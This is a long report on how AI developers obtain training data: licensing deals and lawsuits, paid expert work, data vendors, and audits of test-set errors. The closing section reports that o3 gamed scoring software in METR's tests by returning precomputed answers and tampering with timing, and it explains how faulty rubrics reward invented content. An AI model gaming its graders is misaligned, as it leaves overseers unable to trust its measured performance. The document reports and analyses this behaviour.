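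The Spanish image library Freepik told Reuters that it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies at 2 to 4 cents each. At those prices, even the whole collection would have brought in only $4 million to $8 million from each buyer. A photographer's 1,000 pictures would have brought in $20 to $40 of that, before Freepik took its share.

Shutterstock pays photographers from a contributor fund, according to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, largely on its own stock library and pays contributors a bonus. Photographers would have been paid nothing if their images had been crawled from the web, but the amount they receive depends on sums that the library negotiates and they can't check.

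Adobe marketed Firefly as a safer alternative to models trained on scraped pictures. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney, a competitor trained on data from the web. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe's stock library, which accepted AI-generated work. Adobe had permission to use every file, but some of what Firefly learned still came indirectly from scraped images.

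Getty Images refused to let Stability AI train on its photographs and sued in London and the United States in 2023. In the American case, it alleged that Stability had copied more than 12 million of them. At the London trial, Getty dropped its main copyright claim because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy that the company had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model doesn't store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that had generated pictures with its watermarks.

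In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy. Getty's American lawsuit, which it moved from Delaware to California in August 2025, concerns the training itself. The London judgment leaves a large gap in copyright owners' protection, since a developer can apparently avoid British copyright law by training abroad.

### Music

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024 for up to $150,000 per recording. In its formal answer, Suno conceded that its training data included tens of millions of recordings and essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet, and claimed fair use. The record companies later also alleged that Suno had bypassed YouTube's technical protection to copy songs. That claim could survive even if a court finds that training is fair use, as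 the piracy claims against Anthropic did.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner followed in November. Udio agreed to build a new service on licensed music and stopped letting users download the songs they generated. Warner also settled with Suno that month. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026 and to limit downloads to paying customers. Warner's artists may choose whether to let their voices and names be used. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing Udio.

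The parties didn't publish the sums, so outsiders can't calculate a price per song. The restrictions on downloads suggest that the record companies wanted protection from competition as well as money, since a generated song that stays inside Udio can't compete with their own recordings on Spotify. Judge Chhabria worried about this kind of harm, called market dilution, in the Meta case. The record companies dealt with it by contract, without having to prove it in court.

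In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court held that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics, and that both these copies and ChatGPT's output infringed copyright. It also ruled that Europe's exception for text and data mining covers the analysis of works but not their lasting storage in a model. OpenAI disagreed with the decision, which was still open to appeal.

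The Munich ruling came a week after the London one and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what a model contains. The law differed, and so did the evidence, since GEMA could show that the model reproduced whole passages. If higher courts uphold the German view, a developer will need either a licence for any work its model can reproduce or a reliable way to prevent the model from memorising it. GEMA has offered such a licence since 2024, at 30% of the developer's net income from the product. Unlike Freepik's price of a few cents per picture, the songwriters' payment would grow with that income.

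### Quality, provenance and legal safety

Sellers say licensed data is better, and in some respects it clearly is. A publisher can supply articles from behind its paywall, with correct dates and no menus or advertisements to strip out. Roberts says People Inc.'s delivery is "more direct, more useful" and faster than crawling. VerticalScope's chief executive argues that human conversation will become more valuable as synthetic text spreads across the web, but his company sells such conversation, and forums also receive AI-written posts.

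No developer has published results comparing a model trained on licensed articles with one trained on crawled text. The DataComp-LM tests of mixing in respected sources suggest that any benefit from licensed articles would be smaller for a developer that already filters its web text strictly.

With a licence, a developer knows which company supplied a file and can demand an explanation if something is wrong with it, but may not know who created it. A newspaper editor knows who wrote an article, but Reddit or VerticalScope may know little more about a contributor than a username. Adobe's experience with Firefly also shows how easily unexpected material can enter a licensed collection.

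The evidence for legal safety as a motive is stronger. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial contract. The music companies likewise ended lawsuits by agreeing licences. CNN signed with Google while it was suing the search company Perplexity. Crawlers could already reach much of the licensed text and music, so the developers were often paying for permission more than for access. Display rights are a partial exception, because a chatbot needs a fast and reliable supply of today's articles whatever the courts decide about training.

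Large owners benefit most from this. They can afford to sue, and one contract with News Corp replaces thousands of small negotiations. Digiday reports that smaller publishers struggle to get AI companies' attention. Smaller publishers also need the money more. TheWrap's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that smaller sites lost 60% of their search traffic over two years, compared with 22% for larger ones.

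Collective licences could correct some of this. ProRata offers a single contract to members of an organisation that represents 99% of the Danish news industry, and Google's programme includes regional papers. But ProRata's licence covers only retrieval, and Google's is described in terms of display. For training rights, a small publisher's realistic choices are still to block the crawlers or let them take its text for free.

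## What do paid experts produce, and what does it cost?

Post-training needs some work that licensed archives don't contain because nobody would otherwise write it down, such as a lawyer's judgement of a model's attempt to review a contract. Developers pay specialists to produce this work, mostly through data vendors. The four main products are demonstrations, preference data, rubrics and training environments.

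### Four products from one contract

Suppose a developer wants its model to review contracts, and a vendor assigns the job to a commercial lawyer. She works from a 12-page software contract that limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees, even after a data breach. The contract renews for three years unless the customer cancels 90 days ahead, and it lets the supplier raise prices with 30 days' notice. She writes a prompt asking the model to act for the customer, identify the riskiest terms and suggest new wording.

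**Demonstration.** The lawyer writes a reference answer that explains all three terms and redrafts the liability clause. The developer trains the model on it with next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but usually computes the loss only on the tokens of her answer. The model doesn't learn which parts of her answer mattered most, or how serious it would be to omit one.

**Preference data.** The model writes two answers. Answer A finds all three terms but suggests no wording, while answer B redrafts the liability clause well and misses the renewal. The lawyer prefers A. The developer uses such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number *r* such that

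P(lawyer prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability that the lawyer chooses A is about 73%. Because she chose A, training moves the two scores further apart. Each comparison is quick to make, but it doesn't record the reason for the choice.

**Rubric.** The lawyer lists what a good answer must contain and gives each item a weight. A language model then checks answers against the list. The last column shows how an answer would score if it missed the renewal and invented a right to cancel at any time.

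| Criterion | Weight | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the liability limit and notes that it covers data breaches | 5 | 5 |
| Proposes a higher limit, with an exception for data breaches | 4 | 4 |
| Finds the automatic renewal and the 90-day deadline | 4 | 0 |
| Finds the supplier's right to raise prices | 3 | 3 |
| Cites the correct clause numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Explains the risks in plain language | 2 | 2 |
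| Describes a term that isn't in the contract | −5 | −5 |
| **Total** | **20 available** | **11** |

The answer scores 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55. In training, the model attempts the same task many times and the scores are compared. If the other attempts average 0.70, the flawed answer becomes less likely, but if they average 0.40, it becomes more likely. The score depends heavily on the weights. A client who relied on this answer could be locked in for three years, so another lawyer might have given the renewal 10 points instead of 4.

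*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) explains how rubrics can save money on experts. Experts grade a fixed number of answers once, and the resulting rubric then replaces the experts in training, apart from occasional regrading. AI models can also write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from existing reference answers in medicine and science, where rubrics written by people are scarce. But people still write most of the rubrics that AI laboratories use, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

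To make a training environment, engineers build a simulated law office with email, a folder of drafts and a text editor. The prompt now asks only for comments on the latest draft. The model has to find the right file, read the client's email, edit the clauses and save the result. Software checks that the model changed the correct file, and a language model applies the rubric to the edits. The lawyer designs the task, writes the expected solution and specifies how to score it.

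Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They distinguish an environment from its tasks, each of which is a prompt with a grader. For example, one copy of a spreadsheet program is an environment that can support hundreds of tasks. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, or RL, and it only works if the scores differ. The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds around 70% of the time. Tasks therefore become too easy as the model improves, and the developer has to buy harder ones.

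Developers can also save the successful attempts and train on them as demonstrations, so one environment can supply many worked examples that no expert had to write.

### From cheap labelling to environments

Almost anyone could do much of the early data work, such as marking the bicycles in a photograph or choosing the more polite of two replies. As models improved, their remaining mistakes became harder for a layperson to see. Someone without legal training might well prefer a flawed contract review because it is clear, cites the right clauses and contains good news about cancellation. Developers therefore began to hire lawyers, doctors and programmers.

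The move to environments followed OpenAI's o1, a model trained by RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Mathematics problems need no simulated software, and developers can extract coding tasks from public records automatically. According to Kourabi and Patel, the SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, kept those whose tests failed before the change and passed after it, and ended with 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the total. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Law firms don't publish drafts with automatic tests, so someone has to write legal tasks from scratch. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the fastest growth in tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

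The cost of computing also gives developers a reason to avoid cheap tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model would soon write 500,000 tokens in each attempt, that it would make 64 attempts per task, and that computing would cost $15 per million tokens:

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per training run

If the developer uses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on computing. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a bad task wastes that much. The general argument is sound, but the amount is less certain. The $15 was the public price of xAI's Grok 4, which may be well above what a laboratory pays to run its own model. Attempts at the time were also only about 100,000 tokens long, which would reduce the total to $480. The three work for Mechanize, which sells environments, so they benefit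 if buyers accept higher prices.

### The data vendors

Scale AI used to be the largest supplier. In 2025 Meta bought 49% of it, and some of Scale's team moved to Meta's new AI group. Kourabi and Patel report that several competing laboratories then mostly stopped using Scale, because they didn't want Meta to have access to the data they most wanted. A vendor that receives an order for 5,000 contract-review tasks knows what its customer's next model is supposed to be good at, even without seeing the model.

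Scale may not have lost all of those customers. In October 2026, Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* still listed OpenAI and Google as clients alongside Meta. Scale AI's *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* claims that 90% of leading generative AI developers use the company. But the claim has no date or list of customers, and the figure could include developers that still buy only one small service.

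Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake and Turing were among the companies competing for the work Scale lost. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Surge had annualised revenue of close to $1 billion, and Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) puts Surge's value at roughly $25 billion. Handshake recruits through its university network. Turing specialises in copies of websites and other software where models can practise. Neither Handshake nor Turing publishes detailed accounts.

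These companies also supply competing developers in China. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* puts American vendors' sales to Chinese laboratories at roughly half a billion dollars. Townhall, a conservative outlet, gives the same figure as an annual total and attributes it to Forbes. Chinese customers provided only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more Chinese customers.

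Mercor began in 2023 by matching foreign engineers with American start-ups. Its first client paid $500 a week for an engineer, who received about 70% of that, Fortune (2025) reports. According to Contrary Research, the founders soon replaced their own screening with a 20-minute video interview by AI software. Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants. The vendor then assigns the people it accepts to a project that can last days or months, and they take tasks from a queue until the client has enough.

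Developers are also trying to depend less on vendors. OpenAI runs its own contractor platform, Feather, and is building an internal team to avoid paying vendors' margins. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" from the start. Anthropic prefers to buy from many small environment companies, often as their first customer. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants enough competition among these companies to push prices down.

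### What Mercor's revenue means

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* has the best financial information about any vendor. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

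Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to its contractors. Contractors receive about two thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That leaves Mercor with roughly $205 million of the $614 million to cover its other costs and any profit. The contractors' share has barely changed since the company's first client. Mercor expects to keep 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030, so it is planning either to pay experts a smaller share or to offer more products, such as environments, that it can resell without paying them again.

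Press reports also use a much larger number, the annualised rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor's annualised rate reached $2 billion in June 2026, which means its revenue that month was about $167 million. Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts the rate at $3 billion at the end of October. A year's revenue would match these rates only if customers kept ordering at the same pace, and at least one, Meta, suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March.

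Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He also said that more than five million experts in the company's network are paid to train AI models. That can't be true in any substantial sense, because two thirds of the revenue from the first half of 2026, split among five million people, would come to about $82 each for six months. A more useful number is the roughly 30,000 contractors Mercor hired in 2025, reported in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

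### Pay and working conditions

Mint found Mercor advertising pay of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists, $150 for poets and $45 for a video editor. If contractors receive two thirds of what the client pays, a dermatologist on the top rate costs the client about $375 an hour. Contractors aren't guaranteed a full week of work.

A contractor's effective hourly rate can fall while the advertised rate stays the same. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, identified as Victoria, whose client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task. The platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. If a client cuts the limit from 60 minutes to 40, the pay for a task that used to take a $60-an-hour contractor the full hour drops from $60 to $40, or to nothing if she needs 45 minutes. This is one anonymous account, so it doesn't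 establish how common such cuts are.

Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers, has used bonuses to speed up work. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, told Reuters that Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even someone who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task.

Vendors generally treat these workers as independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to overtime pay or the minimum wage. Former workers sued Scale in December 2024 and Surge in May 2025, claiming that they had been employees. A main issue in such cases is how much the company controls the work, and vendors control it closely. Mercor, for example, requires contractors to use software that tracks their time, partly to stop them from using AI to do the work.

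In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow workers and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, calls the claims unfounded in Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It says it tells workers about its practices and obtains their consent, and that workers must turn on the screen-recording tool themselves. The complaints concern data protection, but if regulators confirmed them, the findings could also help workers who claim to be employees.

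### What environments cost

No vendor publishes a full price list. The price ranges below come from Barber and Denain's interviews and from Kourabi and Patel. Their prices for a simple website copy agree.

| Product | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely |
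| A vendor's contract for three months | Often six or seven figures |

The task prices are consistent with expert wages. If an expert earns $150 an hour and the vendor charges the developer $225 for each hour, then $2,000 pays for about nine hours of work and $200 for less than one. The lowest price therefore leaves very little time for a second expert to try the task.

Exclusive use of an environment costs a developer four to five times as much as shared use. A vendor would have to sell shared use to four or five developers to earn the same amount, which suggests that vendors can find about that many buyers for a popular environment. Developers that share an environment train on the same tasks as their competitors, and any grading mistakes affect all of them.

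Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks if none of it went to the software around them. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, so the tasks and the experts who write them probably account for far more of the spending on environments than the website copies do.

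### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compare the total estimated 2024 revenue of the main data companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of training six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The revenue was 3.1 times the computing cost.

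The revenue total includes everything the data companies sold that year, to any customer and for any model. The computing total covers only the final training runs of six models, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their footnotes. It excludes experiments, abandoned runs and the construction of data centres. The comparison therefore greatly overstates spending on data relative to computing. The revenue estimates are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote about $870 million for Scale in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion, which would make the ratio of data revenue to computing cost even higher.

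Their claim that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 is less credible. They attribute most of that growth to Mercor, but Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at only $34.6 million at the end of 2024. A company of that size could hardly have changed a total that included Scale. The 88-fold figure is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which is a poor measure of growth in total spending.

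Zhu and Kang also examine two smaller projects. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, used about 140,000 training examples and $500,000 of computing. If each example had cost $100, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate that 600 examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times the $360 they report for computing. The $100 per example is an assumption about what people would have charged, and neither project necessarily paid it. Both projects started with an existing model, so the computing costs exclude pretraining.

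The bigger problem is that these examples used very little computing per task. MiniMax spent about $3.60 per example, while Erdil and colleagues projected $2,400 per task for frontier models. At that rate, computing would cost more than the task itself, which usually costs $200 to $2,000. Even if computing cost $480 per task, the two costs would be similar. Zhu and Kang's result may therefore hold for a small model trained on short problems but not for a frontier model that works on a task for hours.

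More recent totals support the same conclusion. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data* quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, who puts spending on all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting the laboratories' own data teams. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. All the vendors together would therefore receive little more than a third of one developer's projected computing budget. DePue doesn't explain his estimate in the quoted passage, but actual spending would have to be nearly three times as high just to match that budget. Human data may well have cost more than the final training runs of 2024, but it costs much less than all the computing developers use to create their models.

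### How much does expert data improve a model?

Human data made a large difference when models had none. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on demonstrations and preferences from about 40 contractors. Evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter model. But most of that improvement came from teaching the model to follow instructions, and the contractors weren't specialists in law or medicine.

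The evidence for expert rubrics is weaker. *Autorubric* (2026), a paper on a system for grading with rubrics, describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on 80% of a set of 402 prompts and testing it on the rest. Experts had written an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. The average score on the test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. If all criteria counted equally, the model met roughly one more criterion in every three or four answers. The reported score is the best of ten measured during training, all on the same test prompts, which exaggerates the gain. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on criteria written by non-experts or AI, so it can't show what the experts' work added.

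There is only indirect evidence of how much experts' contributions improve frontier models. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training. If they are right, post-training has been extremely valuable, but it involved much more computing and many automatically generated tasks as well as expert data. Developers could separate these effects by training the same model with and without the experts' contributions. Their spending suggests that they have run such tests privately and found that expert data helps, although a developer may also buy it without proof because its competitors do.

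## How is expert work checked, and how often is it wrong?

Data vendors check experts' work at several points from job application to delivery, and developers check it again before training on it. No developer has published a full audit of the expert data it bought. The nearest public evidence comes from test sets, collections of hard questions or programming tasks used to measure AI models. Audits of four well-known test sets found faults in roughly 15% to 42% of items, although specialists had reviewed three of the sets before release.

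### From the application to the delivery

In the example of the lawyer who reviews a software contract, the vendor first confirms her identity and qualifications and interviews her, often with AI software. These checks keep out most people without legal training, but they reveal little about how carefully she will work a few weeks into the job. Next she completes a trial task, such as writing a rubric for a sample contract. The trial identifies good lawyers who can't write precise criteria. But applicants know it is a trial, so they may take more care over it than over later work.

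During the project, the vendor mixes in hidden checks, which are tasks it already has the answers to. These catch carelessness only on questions with a settled answer, such as whether the contract renews automatically. It can also take many tasks to catch someone. Suppose 5% of tasks are hidden checks and the lawyer gets one task in five wrong. After 40 tasks she will have seen about two checks, and she has a 64% chance (0.8²) of passing both. After 200 tasks she will have seen about ten, and her chance of passing them all is about 11%. A project that lasts a few days may therefore end before the vendor notices her errors.

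The vendor can also give the same task to another lawyer, who doesn't see the first answer. Differences between the two answers reveal slips and unclear instructions, but the comparison misses mistakes that both lawyers make, and the vendor pays for the work twice. A senior reviewer costs less because she reads finished work instead of redoing it, and she can catch poor judgement that no answer key covers. But if she has ten minutes to review an answer that took an hour to write, she can check only whether it looks right.

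Software then runs automatic tests on every item. It can confirm that a file opens, that code runs or that a rubric's weights add up, but it misses anything nobody wrote a test for. A language model can also detect gaps in content, such as a rubric for a contract task that never mentions the renewal clause. It is least reliable on tasks that models still get wrong, which are the ones developers most want to buy.

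Finally, the developer decides whether to accept the delivery. It can run its own model on the tasks and look at those the model never solves, some of which will be broken. It can also have its staff read a sample, but a small sample can miss rare faults. If 2% of 5,000 tasks are faulty, a random sample of 50 will contain no faulty tasks about 36% of the time.

### What agreement between graders means

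Vendors often measure quality by how often two graders agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because graders who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two graders mark the same 200 answers as follows:

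| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 145 | 15 |
| Grader A fails | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%, and each passes 160, or 80%. Two graders who passed 80% of answers at random would both pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

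The table also shows why 85% flatters these graders. Of the 40 answers that grader A failed, grader B passed 15.

Preference data has a similar problem. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment with GPT-3, two contractors chose the same answer about 73% of the time. If they would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.46. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since people want different things from an answer.

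Even a kappa of 1 doesn't prove that the graders are right. Two lawyers who learned the same outdated rule will agree on the wrong answer. A majority of reviewers can also be wrong when one dissenter is right. In reviews of Humanity's Last Exam, a test set covered below, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted, so a majority vote would have thrown out a sound question.

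### Chatbot answers, false identities and pay

Two contractors who paste the same question into the same chatbot will also agree, but the developer gets the chatbot's answer, including its mistakes, instead of the expert judgement it paid for. Contractors have a strong reason to use a chatbot, because one who finishes a $60 task in ten minutes instead of an hour earns the equivalent of $360 an hour.

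In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The experiment was small and used general workers. Lawyers and doctors have more to lose if a vendor catches them using a model, but the time they save is also worth more. No comparable measurement exists for them.

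In the best-known report about a vendor, Inc. magazine said in 2025, citing internal documents, that a Scale AI programme supplying expert work to Google had struggled with "spam" in 2023 and 2024, including gibberish, false information and chatbot text. Scale replied that its safeguards removed spam before delivery. The documents are better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but they can't establish how much bad work reached Google.

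Screening a contractor doesn't help if someone else uses the account afterwards. Business Insider reported in 2025 that people were offering contractors' accounts for sale in Facebook groups. A vendor can repeat its identity checks or monitor contractors' screens, as Mercor and Outlier do, though this gives honest workers somewhat less privacy.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the pay for simple online tasks in 2009 and found that people who earned more did more tasks but did them no more accurately. For difficult work, time limits probably affect accuracy more than pay does. A lawyer whose pay stops after 40 minutes has no financial reason to keep looking for the renewal clause. A reviewer hurrying to earn a speed bonus like Outlier's would miss much of what the contractor missed. No public study has measured how time limits affect the accuracy of expert training data.

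### What audits of test sets found

Test sets are an imperfect stand-in for training data. The same kinds of people produce both. Scale AI, for example, recruited reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam from its freelance platform, Outlier. But outsiders can report mistakes in a public test set, which they can't do for private training tasks. Test developers also look for questions that models get wrong, which concentrates mistakes in the test set.

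**Humanity's Last Exam** is a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. The two organizations offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to test their questions on leading models first and could submit only those the models failed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 went on to human review.

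A question with a wrong official answer passes this test easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the other 950. That leaves 190 questions with correct answers and nearly all of the 50 with wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21% before human review.

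*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's reviewers all had graduate degrees, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. The organisers therefore had students from top American universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions, and made corrections after each round. They finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

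The measured error rate also depends on the rule for counting an error. In biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues found 18% disagreement after several reviewers had considered each question, and 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement. The higher figure is close to an earlier estimate by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

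A team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, later checked all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). The team confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The team's test results suggest that roughly 26% of the set had a more serious fault, one that required changing the question or answer. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 percentage points on these items and by 9.95 points on the whole set. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed items' share of the set is 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or about 26%. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share.

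Some of those corrections are debatable. One question asked how often a model accepts words proposed by an identical copy of itself. The official answer, which an engineer could defend, was slightly less than always, because chips round numbers differently in the two calculations. The Alibaba team changed it to always. Alibaba also develops AI models, and its reviewers saw models' answers while deciding, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give.

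The explanations were worse than the answers. Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't confirm at the first stage, they judged 66% of the explanations invalid. The exam's scoring ignores explanations, but a developer that used these explanations as demonstrations would train its model on bad reasoning.

Epoch AI commissioned the **FrontierMath** problems from more than 60 mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI, and other mathematicians reviewed each one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that further reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. These changes addressed errors in 42% of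 the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

The set changed between the two reviews, and some of the 135 corrections may have been minor, so the real difference is smaller than the gap between 5% and 42%. Even so, the reviewers in 2024 probably missed many errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so it is tempting to follow the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently. Models couldn't help in 2024 because the best ones solved less than 2% of the problems.

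**SWE-bench Verified** is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. To select them in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and discarded more than two thirds. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

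That is at least 16% of the full set. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one case, the tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't include. The audit looked only at tasks the model often failed, so it couldn't find many tests that were lenient enough to pass bad code.

OpenAI recommended **SWE-bench Pro**, a set of 731 tasks, as a replacement, then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set). The engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The 445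 unflagged tasks did not get the same scrutiny.

The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of those, even if it also passed every sound task. Some broken tasks therefore give credit when they shouldn't, which matters a lot in training.

These audits don't measure the error rate of expert training data. That rate could be higher than the audits found, because paid contractors may work faster than the people who write a famous test, and outsiders can't correct their work. It could also be lower, because developers can discard tasks their model never solves, which removes many with wrong answers or impossible tests. The audits do show that ordinary expert review can leave serious faults in a fifth or more of very difficult material.

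### What faulty scoring teaches a model

A broken task distorts the score if it is in a test set, but in training it can change the model itself, depending on the fault. If the tests are so strict that every attempt fails, the task only wastes money. But if a few attempts pass by guessing an unstated requirement, training reinforces the guess. A model's memory can help it make such guesses. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes.

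Lenient scoring does more harm because it rewards bad work. Under the lawyer's rubric, an answer that missed the renewal and invented a right to cancel scored 11 out of 20, or 0.55. Without the five-point penalty for inventing terms, it would score 16, or 0.80. If the model's other attempts averaged 0.70, training would then make the model more likely to invent the right to cancel, instead of less.

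Models can also attack the scoring software. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, instead of writing a faster program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it and interfered with the timing. METR found such behaviour in only 0.7% of attempts on a larger and more varied set of tasks, so the rate depends heavily on the task and how much of the scoring the model can see.

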